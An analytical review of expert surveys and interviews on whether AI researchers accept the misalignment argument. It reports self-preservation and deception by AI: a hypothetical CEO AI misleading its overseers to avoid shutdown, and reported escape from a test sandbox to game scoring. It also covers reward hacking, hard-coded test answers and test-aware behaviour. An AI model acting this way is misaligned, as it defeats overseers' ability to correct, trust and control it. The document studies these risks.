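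Another question has some bearing on correction. Of 912 respondents, only 20% gave better than even odds that users of typical advanced systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Engineers who can't find out why a system did something will have more trouble repairing it, but poor explanations don't make a system resist repair. The result therefore supports only the milder half of the correction premise.

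The surveys provide more evidence on the capability premise than on the argument's other premises. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. It asks others when every occupation will be fully automatable. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

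| Answers given | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast dates have moved earlier since 2022 under both definitions. A job is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two columns describe nearly the same event, but their dates differ by 56 to 104 years. Grace and colleagues don't know why. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation", or the preceding questions about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. A researcher who accepts the capability premise under one description may therefore expect the capability to arrive beyond anyone's lifetime under the other.

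Skeptics of the capability premise can cite a smaller survey. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published it in 2025 in a panel report on the future of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues quote two of its results. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

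The first figure is about one route to AGI, and the capability premise doesn't depend on any particular route. A researcher could accept the premise in full while thinking that today's methods will stall, if they expect someone to find better ones in the 2030s. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The UCL team did not define AGI or specify a date, so those who agreed may have had in mind anything from a better chatbot in 2026 to a superintelligence in 2200.

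### Why the narrower catastrophe got the higher probability

AI Impacts also asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent sees only one of three versions of the question.

| Stated cause | 2022: respondents, median, mean | 2023: respondents, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% |
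| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% |

The second row should not exceed the first, because it covers only some of the same cases. The first row gives the probability that AI advances cause such a catastrophe in any way, including through a war fought with weapons that AI helped to design. The second gives the probability that they cause it because people cannot control the systems. Yet the median in the second row was twice the median in the first in both years.

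Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the two groups should have held similar opinions. The means in 2023 differed by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2. Random assignment alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

More likely, naming a cause makes a catastrophe easier to picture. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a similar error in 1983, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. The question about "human inability to control" is also the closest to the misalignment argument. Researchers who had already settled on a probability of losing control would have included it in their answer about "future AI advances" too. The higher answers to the narrower question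 suggest that many had not, and that they formed an estimate on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

The medians exaggerate the effect, though. Respondents tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. In 2023, the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three versions. The highest share must belong to the question about control, since a median of 10% requires about half the respondents to answer 10% or more. That share therefore differed by at most about ten percentage points between versions with medians of 5% and 10%.

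The same caution applies to the newest result. Portfolio reports that the median for "future AI advances" doubled to 10% in December 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, barely enough to bring the median to 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

These probabilities also cover more than the misalignment argument. Grace concedes that it isn't clear which disasters respondents had in mind. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, and "disempowerment" could include a future in which a few people use AI to rule everyone else. That would be misuse, and the AI could be doing what its makers intended.

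### The UCL survey's open question

O'Donovan and colleagues wanted to know what researchers would raise without being prompted. They emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from the author lists of about 43,000 AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the final dataset includes 4,260 people. Of these, 77% worked in universities or research organizations, and 75% said their job mostly involved AI.

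When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer, and the team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, the same as privacy, and existential risk for 3.4%, slightly more than overuse.

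O'Donovan and colleagues summarize this as only 3% of researchers prioritizing existential risks. That is accurate for the existential risk category but too low for the misalignment argument as a whole. The team could place an answer in up to three categories, and the listed shares add up to about 137%, so the share of answers that mention either alignment or existential risk is between 4.0% and 7.4%. Three neighbouring categories might contain more relevant answers: advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). If none of these categories overlapped and every answer in them was relevant, the total would be 12%. Even that upper estimate is only about half the combined share for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, which is nearly 25%.

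The categories are rough. The team's example of a worry about alignment and control is that people make "increasingly high-stakes decisions" with AI without knowing whether it is aligned with our interests. That could equally be about a superintelligence or a bank that lets a model approve loans. Their example of misuse, a powerful tool in "the wrong hands", sounds more like malicious use.

Some individual answers are more revealing than the totals. One researcher, whose answer the team filed under malicious use, wrote "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" and compared that idea to HAL 9000 and Skynet, murderous computers from two films. This person had plainly heard that AI might pursue its own ends, but they rejected the Hollywood version of the idea, which Russell also rejects. Another respondent wrote "Nothing, it's just a software", which is close to expecting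 that an AI system's faults will be ordinary bugs.

Belief in AGI makes a small difference. Among researchers who think AGI is inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who think it is not. The second group was much more likely to worry most about hype (10% against 2%), which makes sense if they reject the premise that AI will become that capable. But about 95% of those who think AGI is inevitable had a different top worry, so disbelief in powerful AI can't be the main reason so few people named existential risk or alignment.

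### Why both results can be true

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that people will eventually lose control of advanced AI, and is certain that faked videos will distort the next election. She could truthfully tell AI Impacts that Russell's problem is very important and tell UCL that misinformation worries her most. Respondents can rate any number of problems as very important, but they can name only one main worry. If 54 researchers in a hundred call alignment very important and 7 name it as their main worry, the two results are consistent as long as the other 47 rank some other worry higher.

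AI Impacts' own results suggest that many researchers are in this position. Its survey asks how much concern each of several scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, and respondents can mark any number of them as deserving "substantial" or "extreme" concern. In December 2024, according to Portfolio, 83% did so for the spread of false information and 77% for the manipulation of public opinion. A smaller share, but still almost half (46%), did so for a powerful AI with wrongly set goals. These respondents had not taken the UCL survey and were given a list of scenarios, but they too put harm done by people well ahead of harm from an AI's own goals.

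The scenario ratings are also ambiguous, as Grace and colleagues point out, since a scenario can deserve concern because it would be disastrous or because it is likely. False information is already common, whereas researchers disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Someone who thinks a loss of control would be incomparably worse than misinformation may therefore still rate misinformation as the greater concern.

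People who are optimistic about AI can accept the argument too. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68.3% thought that machines that surpass people were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a similar result from Luye Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 AI scientists. The largest group in that survey, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

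Support for safety work is broader than support for the misalignment argument. In December 2024, 72% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more or much more, about the same as the 70% in 2023. But AI Impacts defines such research as any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, so a researcher who cares only about unfair hiring software could also want it prioritized more. The survey's examples include making models easier to interpret and studying policy. In 2023, AI Impacts added work on bias to the examples for some respondents, which made no significant difference to their answers.

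Respondents didn't have to state the argument in either survey, so a researcher could dismiss it in UCL's text box thinking it was about HAL 9000, or endorse it on AI Impacts' form thinking it was about careless product requirements. The two results are best read as upper and lower limits on how many researchers take the misalignment argument seriously. The 54% is a high estimate because it includes people who accept little more than the specification premise. The UCL figure is far too low because it leaves out everyone who takes the argument seriously but is more worried about something else.

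### The dispute over questions and response rates

O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts questions undermine the value of the findings. They object that AI Impacts treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking them for the probability of extinction hides their uncertainty and disagreement and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

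The objection about privileged knowledge has some force. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting, and they treat the large effect of question wording on the answers as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. They cite an extreme case from Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

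Grace doubts that this discredits her own figures. She argues in the FAQ that a person whose real estimate was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that, as far as she knew, nobody had replicated Karger's result. Her more persuasive defence is that the answers are useful even if they are poor forecasts, because they can refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk.

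The complaint about other kinds of risk applies to the Russell questions but is too strong as a criticism of the whole survey. The Russell questions presented one argument about one problem, and AI Impacts did not ask respondents to weigh it against a rival account of what is wrong with AI. Elsewhere, the survey asked about misinformation, inequality, authoritarian rule and biased systems, and Grace says that half the respondents saw those questions before any mention of extinction. The survey also let people divide their probabilities among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, and in 2023, 64% put some probability on both extremes.

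Grace in turn criticizes the UCL survey for a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for her own in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues give their rate as 7.6%. Both UCL figures are correct, but they are for different stages of the survey. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%) and 4,260 are in the final dataset (4.3%). The AI Impacts figure of 15% includes everyone who entered any response, so the fair comparison is with UCL's 7.6%. If only people who reached the end are counted, the rates are 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for UCL. AI Impacts also excluded bounced addresses, which raises its rate slightly. Its response rate was still two to three times UCL's, probably in part because it paid people and UCL did not.

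The advantage has since shrunk, with the December 2024 survey getting a response rate of 10%. Grace also faults the UCL team for leaving out a fifth of their completed surveys, but by Portfolio's numbers AI Impacts set aside 472 of its 2,052 responses in the fourth survey, or 23%. UCL excluded people who had not clicked "yes" on the consent form, and AI Impacts excluded people who should not have been invited.

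A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who ignore a survey think differently from those who answer. AI Impacts tried to prevent this in 2023 by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered any questions continued to the end, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. Grace also separately analyzed respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so it is unlikely that people already worried about the topic produced the overall result.

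Her check can't show what the 85% who didn't respond believe. In the worst case, if all of them gave the danger less than a 10% chance, only 6% to 8% of all invited researchers would give it 10% or more, compared with 41% to 51% of respondents. The response rate alone doesn't exclude this case, though nobody thinks it is true. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey to explain why, and only twelve did. One was concerned that such surveys draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". If many researchers decline for that reason, the surveys overstate support for the argument.

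*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the different possibility that expert surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers would tend to accept the capability premise sooner than their colleagues, but it is less clear how they would view the rest of the argument.

In the 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues report that 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. But the paper also gives the first group's median for the same outcomes as 5%, and it would have to be above 10% if 71% of them had answered above 10%. The 71% figure is therefore best left out. The answers to the extinction questions, where the two groups' medians were 9% and 5%, are a safer comparison.

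Both surveys probably also miss many of the people who build the most advanced models. AI Impacts finds its respondents through academic publications, and the leading companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. More than three-quarters of UCL's respondents worked at universities or research organizations. Researchers in companies were more likely than the others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and 7% of them worried most about hype, compared with 4% elsewhere.

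### A small poll from October 2026

All these answers predate the incidents of 2026. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes an investigation which found that OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment in July and attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to game it. A researcher who in 2024 thought AI systems were unlikely to take such actions might answer differently now.

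The only later figures come from an online poll of 103 AI researchers, which the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026 and the Romanian technology site Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In the poll, 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI system capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. AGI already existed according to 22.3%, and another 43.7% expected it within five years, although 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

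Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random, a figure of 30% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The poll's wording also differs from that of the older surveys, so it can't show that opinion has shifted. When the question described a major risk from self-improving AI, nearly two-thirds of respondents found it at least somewhat plausible. But most thought the main dangers were how people use AI and what its spread does to society.

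## Interviews: the reasons researchers give

The large surveys measured how many researchers took the misalignment argument seriously but collected little information about why. The best evidence about their reasons comes from 97 interviews with AI researchers. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, held them over Zoom in February and March 2022, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates explained parts of the argument, asked what the researcher thought of them, and often argued back. The interviews took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Gates's main example of a powerful language model was GPT-3.

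### The sample and the two questions

*Interviews*, the project's web page, describes 92 of the interviewees as randomly selected from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The other five were outside recommendations. Gates (2022) said in a talk at Stanford that June that the invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid biasing the sample. But by Gates's rough estimate, fewer than 5% of the people invited from the conferences took part. Only the invitations were random, and Gates thought that the people who accepted were probably unusually sociable, or wanted the payment.

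The median interviewee was 30 years old. Eighty-seven were men, 57 worked in the United States, and 38 were doctoral students. Only 21 worked solely in industry, and only three had the job title of software engineer, so the interviews are much better evidence about young academics than about the engineers who build commercial systems. Three people said they already worked on alignment, so nearly all the rest were practitioners.

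Gates asked each researcher to imagine a "CEO AI", a system able to run a company. Its owner tells it to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Gates pointed out that researchers struggle to turn such wishes into a formula that a machine can optimize, and that they might still struggle in the future. In the alignment question, Gates then asked what the researcher thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to" and that this is dangerous.

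For the shutdown question, Gates continued the story of the CEO AI. The AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. Its objective requires human approval, and the humans want a one-page memo, so it writes them a memo that leaves out some information. It can achieve more of its objective if it keeps running, even though nobody has given it a wish to survive. Gates then asked about the argument, set out in the interview script, that a very intelligent system will have a reason to stop people from switching it off or restricting how it pursues its goals. The argument again concludes that this is dangerous.

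The alignment question is mostly about the specification premise, and the shutdown question is about instrumental convergence. Each question combines a claim about how systems will behave with a claim that the behaviour is dangerous. A researcher who accepted the claim about behaviour but doubted the danger had no simple way to answer.

### How many researchers accepted each argument

Of the 97 interviewees, 55 called the alignment argument valid at some point in the conversation, 40 never did, and 2 gave no answer. But 58 called it invalid at some point, and since only 40 never called it valid, at least 18 people said both. The share of those who answered who accepted the argument is 58% if everyone who ever said "valid" is counted as accepting it, but at most 39% if anyone who ever said "invalid" is counted as rejecting it.

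On the shutdown question, again 55 people called the argument valid at some point, 36 never did, and 6 gave no answer. At some point 51 people called it invalid, so at least 15 called it both valid and invalid.

The similarity between the two results is surprising because in the June talk, which drew on 86 of the interviews, Gates had the impression that researchers were "much less agreeable" about shutdown than about the earlier questions. A likely explanation is that the final count used a lenient standard for both arguments, in which a single "valid" counted as acceptance however many doubts surrounded it. Gates also sometimes ran out of time before reaching the shutdown question, but only six answers are missing, too few to explain the difference.

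The result can be consistent with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which respondents rated power-seeking the least likely of eleven traits, because the two studies asked different questions. Gates asked whether a system would have an incentive, while AI Impacts asked what advanced systems would be like in 2043. A researcher can agree that a determined profit-maximizer would have a reason to avoid shutdown and still think that nobody will build one.

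The counts depend on judgment as well. One person, who was not blinded, sorted most of the answers into categories. Gates corrected some of the work but did not check all of it. Some interviewees may also have conceded a point out of politeness, since the interviewer was friendly, was paying them, and had an answer to most objections.

Differences between research areas are even less certain. The analysis classified researchers by area in two ways, by how they described their work in the interview and by their websites and Google Scholar pages. For each argument, the table gives the share of researchers who never called it valid.

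| Research area | Alignment, by own description | Alignment, by web pages | Shutdown, by own description | Shutdown, by web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 62% | 57% | 50% | 47% |
| Language | 57% | 58% | 38% | 45% |
| Deep learning | 55% | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Theory | 44% | 56% | 50% | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31% | 30% | 38% | 42% |
| Robotics | 20% | 38% | 60% | 50% |
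| Near-term safety | 17% | 18% | 17% | 29% |

These groups contain between 5 and 25 people, and one person can belong to several. Deep learning researchers look skeptical of the alignment argument under one classification and receptive under the other. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates calls the data on research areas "chaotic" and distrusts most of it. The contrast between computer vision and reinforcement learning, however, appears under both classifications. Reinforcement learning researchers choose reward functions as part of their work, and may have seen more of them go wrong.

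Gates also found that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments. The correlation was 0.37 among 67 people, but Gates tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so a few would look strong by chance.

Most interviewees (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, and Gates noted that those who had heard the term couldn't necessarily define it. About half of the people new to the term (30 people) called the argument for alignment valid, compared with a little under two-thirds of those who knew it. Familiarity therefore made some difference, although many researchers accepted the argument within an hour of first hearing it and others who knew the term rejected it. A later survey built on these objections examined the effect of familiarity more directly.

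### Doubts that such systems will exist

Before either question, Gates asked whether anyone would ever build an AI system that could do all current human jobs, and when. About 75% said at some point that this would happen. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years and 40% in 50 to 200 years, though some people gave more than one answer. Another 22% said it would never happen. This group was less likely to call either argument valid, as one would expect if they rejected the premise about AI's capabilities.

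Researchers who answered "never" most often said they couldn't see such a system coming from current progress. In *Interview with cvgig* (Gates, 2022), an anonymized transcript, a computational neuroscientist granted that AI was improving exponentially but said that "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential". Growth that will soon level off can at first look the same as growth that will continue. This researcher expected general AI to take more than 50 years and require several large technical advances. Others told Gates that machines would lack human creativity or would need a body. Gates usually replied that evolution had produced human intelligence and that engineers are often more efficient than evolution.

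Some people held their opinions on this loosely. Nine of the 30 who said at any point that such AI would never arrive also gave a date for it in the same conversation. Forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys have moved earlier since 2022, so the argument from current progress has probably lost supporters.

### "Reward functions don't work this way"

Many researchers replied that nobody would design the objective so badly, which was one of the two most common reasons for rejecting the shutdown argument. Gates gives one version of this reply as "reward functions don't work this way" and another as a prediction that designers will do better in future, and both deny the specification premise.

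Gates's talk included a counterexample from the boat-racing video game Coast Runners. The designers wanted an AI system to learn to win races and rewarded it for points. The system learned to steer the boat in circles in a corner of the course where bonus items kept reappearing, because collecting them earned more points than racing. These designers had not intended to write a bad objective either. They chose a score that normally goes up when a player does well, but it stopped being a good measure once a system optimized it.

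The boat is good evidence that competent people make this mistake, but anyone who watched it for a minute would notice and change the reward. A researcher could therefore accept that first attempts at an objective will be wrong and still expect the final one to be good enough. The disagreement is then about the correction premise.

The objection mostly fails to answer the shutdown question, because the argument doesn't depend on anyone putting survival into the objective. In Gates's example, the designers required human approval, a safeguard an engineer would naturally add, and this requirement gave the system a reason to mislead people. Some researchers suggested not telling the system that it could be shut down. Gates answered that a system able to operate in the real world would work this out.

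Better design could still change a system's incentives. When the Stanford audience asked about differing human values, Gates described research on systems that remain uncertain about their goal and so have a reason to ask people what they want. A researcher with such a design in mind has a serious answer to the argument. Trusting future designers to be careful is a much weaker answer, and it doesn't address goal misgeneralization, which a better objective would not prevent. Gates didn't mention that possibility in either question. Both questions were worded as if a designer writes down an objective and the machine optimizes it, so it was natural for researchers to reply that the designer should write a better one.

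### Perfect alignment and the word "exactly"

Another group of researchers told Gates that perfect alignment isn't needed. The alignment question encourages this reply by claiming that AI systems will fail to do "exactly" what their designers intended. Taken literally, that is almost certainly true but not very alarming, since no engineered product does exactly what its designers intended and most are safe anyway. An engineer who fully accepts that designers can't specify everything they want might therefore still call the argument invalid because of the word "dangerous", while another might call it valid because the first half is obvious.

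The question is partly at fault, but researchers who objected to perfection were also answering the argument as its proponents had put it to them. In the talk, Gates repeatedly described the danger as coming from systems that are not "perfectly aligned" with human values. Russell used nearly the same words in the 2014 passage that the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

A slightly wrong goal can be good enough, as in this invented example. Suppose a CEO AI chooses how hard to run a factory, on a scale from 0 to 20. Running it at level x earns 10x and causes x² of pollution damage, so the true value to everyone is 10x − x², which peaks at 25 when x is 5. If the designers underestimate the damage by a tenth, the system maximizes 10x − 0.9x² and chooses about 5.6. The true value is then 24.7, about 1% below the best possible.

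If the designers leave out pollution, the system maximizes 10x and runs the factory at 20. The true value is then 200 − 400, or −200. A weaker system with the same faulty objective that could run the factory only up to 8 would still produce a value of 16.

The objection therefore holds when an objective gives something slightly the wrong weight, but not when it leaves out something important. It is also more reasonable for weak systems than for strong ones, since the same omission did no great harm until the system could push the factory to its limit. The researchers who raised it found a real flaw in the argument's wording. To answer the argument itself, they would also have to explain why designers won't leave out anything important, or why someone will notice the omission in time.

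### Ordinary progress, testing and oversight

The first common reason listed for rejecting the alignment argument is that researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI. Some people who gave this reason may have meant that specifying goals will get easier. Others may have meant that developers will repair failures as they appear, which would contradict the correction premise. Gates said the view was confusing, and replied that companies may not have the right incentives to align their systems fully with human values.

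A 2023 essay, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, gives a stronger version of the objection. It argues that most problems caused by new capabilities will be "ordinary engineering challenges", because past advances did not make existing alignment techniques useless and future ones should not either. The strength of this argument depends on how closely future systems resemble past ones.

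The best reply is that ordinary development fixes the failures that somebody notices and has a reason to fix. A chatbot that insults customers loses sales, so its makers will improve it. But if telling customers what they want to hear increases sales, the makers may train the chatbot to do so even more.

But some safety specialists have moved towards the optimists' view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thinks current strategies for keeping AI under control will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer still considers some of the biggest problems "far from solved". But people who know the argument well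 can hold this objection, so a practitioner who raised it in 2022 did not necessarily misunderstand the argument.

Others rejected the correction premise, telling Gates that people would test systems before release and that things would turn out fine. Gates asked the shutdown question partly to answer this objection, since a system with a reason to avoid being shut down also has a reason to pass the tests. Many researchers did not take it that way and again said that designers would choose a better objective or that people would be watching.

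In the talk, Gates concluded that people may get only "one shot" at aligning such a system, because a capable enough misaligned system will not let them try again. A tester can fairly object that systems become capable gradually, so weak systems with wrong goals should fail first, in ways that people can see and study. This objection, in its strongest remaining form, depends on whether developers learn the right lesson from those early failures or merely train systems to avoid the particular mistakes they caught. In March 2022 a researcher could also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, but by 2026 that assumption had become doubtful.

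The other main reason researchers gave for rejecting the shutdown argument was that AI systems would be overseen. Some expected people to physically stop a misbehaving system, and others expected one AI to monitor another. Gates welcomed oversight but thought it "trickier than just putting a human in charge", because a system that reasons as well as its supervisor could foresee an attempt to stop it, then copy itself elsewhere or deceive the supervisor into not trying. Gates conceded that no system at the time did anything like this.

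The reply applies even if the system doesn't plot against people. According to another 2023 essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, current methods depend on human supervision, and people "won't be able to reliably supervise" models that surpass them. If nobody in the company can follow the CEO AI's accounts, nobody can tell whether its memo is honest. The same essay calls the problem solvable and open to experimental study by machine learning researchers. Having one AI watch another may be part of the solution if the two don't share the same faults. Researchers who counted on oversight were thus relying on methods that others were still trying to invent, though that isn't unreasonable if the dangerous systems are decades away.

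### Objections that leave the premises alone

Some interviewees pointed out that humans are misaligned too. People disagree, cheat and start wars, and civilization has survived, so perhaps misaligned AI would be no worse. This objection challenges the conclusion without denying any of the five premises, by suggesting a limit on how dangerous the results could be.

Gates replied that most people have far less power than a very advanced AI would, that people resemble one another more than they would resemble an AI, and that developers can choose what they build. The point about power is the best of these. *AI Survival Stories*, an exchange between philosophers about how humanity might survive powerful AI, notes that deterrence keeps states at peace only when their strength is comparable. The point about resemblance is weaker now that developers train their models on human writing. Developers'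 ability to choose what they build is a reason to work on alignment, but it doesn't make a failure any more dangerous.

The comparison with humans can also make the argument more persuasive. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, gave the analogy that primates "built something that was very slightly smarter than them, and very slightly unaligned", namely humanity, and monkeys now have no say in what happens to them. Duvenaud described himself as a hanger-on in AI safety circles, so he is not a typical interviewee. But his analogy illustrates a point missing from the objection. Humans have been a tolerable risk to one another partly because no group of them has been as far ahead of the rest as people are ahead of monkeys.

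Seventeen interviewees worried more about misuse than misalignment, and 11 thought advanced AI was less dangerous than other large threats. These are minimum counts, because Gates did not ask everyone to compare the risks. Russia invaded Ukraine during the weeks of the interviews, and Gates thought the invasion had influenced some answers.

The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* named government surveillance and military targeting as the main risks of AI, and thought "climate change, pandemic or nuclear war" more likely than AI to make society collapse. But when asked the alignment question, the neuroscientist replied "I completely agree", and began with the specification premise, that even a perfect optimizer needs a clearly stated objective. The neuroscientist then raised a different difficulty, that a society or a company could never agree on an objective. To give people what they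 want, the neuroscientist added, such a system would have to either be a person itself or control people completely. If it controlled people, it would be only a tool that some people used within a system of control.

Disagreement about the objective is a serious problem, but it is different from the misalignment problem Gates had described, which would apply even if a single owner knew precisely what they wanted. The tags don't show whether someone accepts the misalignment argument for the reasons behind it or accepts a related argument, and the neuroscientist's answer included some of both.

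The objection about misuse is hard to refute as a claim about priorities, because it is compatible with every premise of the misalignment argument. The two dangers can also combine. Duvenaud expected AI to strengthen existing governments and institutions, which he already distrusted, and he also worried about runaway machines. Concern about misuse isn't evidence against misalignment, since reducing one danger doesn't remove the other.

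Gates was most sympathetic to researchers who said that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer to being built. Someone worrying about alignment in the 1950s, without knowing about deep learning, could have achieved little. This is a good reason to wait if advanced AI is, as Gates put it, 300 years away, but a poor one if it is 20 years away. Because the objection depends on how soon advanced AI is expected, a researcher who held it in 2022 ought to reconsider it whenever that forecast changes.

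Some researchers answered the shutdown question by saying that AI would not become conscious. This reply clearly addressed a different argument, because Gates had explained the incentive to avoid shutdown without mentioning consciousness. Gates tried to steer people away from the subject, which came up often enough to suggest that some of them were responding to a familiar film plot instead of Gates's example.

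### Five months later

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. Gates did not ask what the effect on their beliefs was, so the 51% doesn't measure how many people Gates persuaded. People who had called the alignment argument valid reported a lasting effect less often (45%) than the others (roughly 60%), possibly because they had less to change.

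Gates also asked 58 people during the interview whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes. That share is too high to apply to the whole sample, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. Gates found that those who said yes were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later.

For the same reason, Gates asked only 55 people about working on alignment, and asked those who had rejected the arguments less often. Thirteen were potentially interested, and three more already did such work. None of those 13 were among the 12 people who later took new action, though 11 of them answered the follow-up email. If those 11 had taken new action at the same rate as the people who had said no, about three would have done so. The difference could be chance with numbers this small, but it also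 suggests that interest expressed at the end of a friendly conversation means little.

Those who declined mostly said that they had other interests and skills, or that the problem was not theirs to solve. According to *Interviews*, some said they would first need to see examples of the risk in current systems. That was a reasonable demand in March 2022, when Gates could offer little more than the example of a simulated boat going round in circles. Researchers have since found coding agents that hard-code the answers to their tests and models that behave differently in tests than in real use, so the same people might answer differently today.

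## Whether unfamiliarity explains doubt

Some practitioners may doubt the misalignment argument only because they have never studied it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI and concluded that skepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with alignment research than from disagreement with its premises. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) If he is right, explaining the argument well should remove much of the doubt. His data show a weak link between knowledge and belief, but several other explanations would also account for it.

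### The sample and its groups

Field emailed about 1,090 people, and roughly 10% responded. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his project. The answers date from between June 2024, when one of the texts he asked people to read came out, and January 2025, the date of his paper.

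The groups he compares are smaller than one of his charts shows. He reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did something else. These percentages exactly fit 86 people, divided into groups of 57, 14, 8 and 7. The chart gives groups of 73, 18, 10 and 9, apparently because he applied the percentages to all 111 respondents. His average scores for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, such as 1.86 (13/7) and 4.71 (33/7), so they probably come from only seven people.

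### Knowing the term and knowing the idea

Field asked respondents how well they knew eight terms, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety terms were the AI alignment problem, scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), instrumental convergence, and coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). Respondents could answer "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" or "know it well".

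Among respondents, 47% knew the alignment problem at least fairly well, compared with 23% for scalable oversight, 21% for instrumental convergence and 8% for coherent extrapolated volition. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had *heard of* instrumental convergence. In the results section, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The remaining 16% or so knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of the term.

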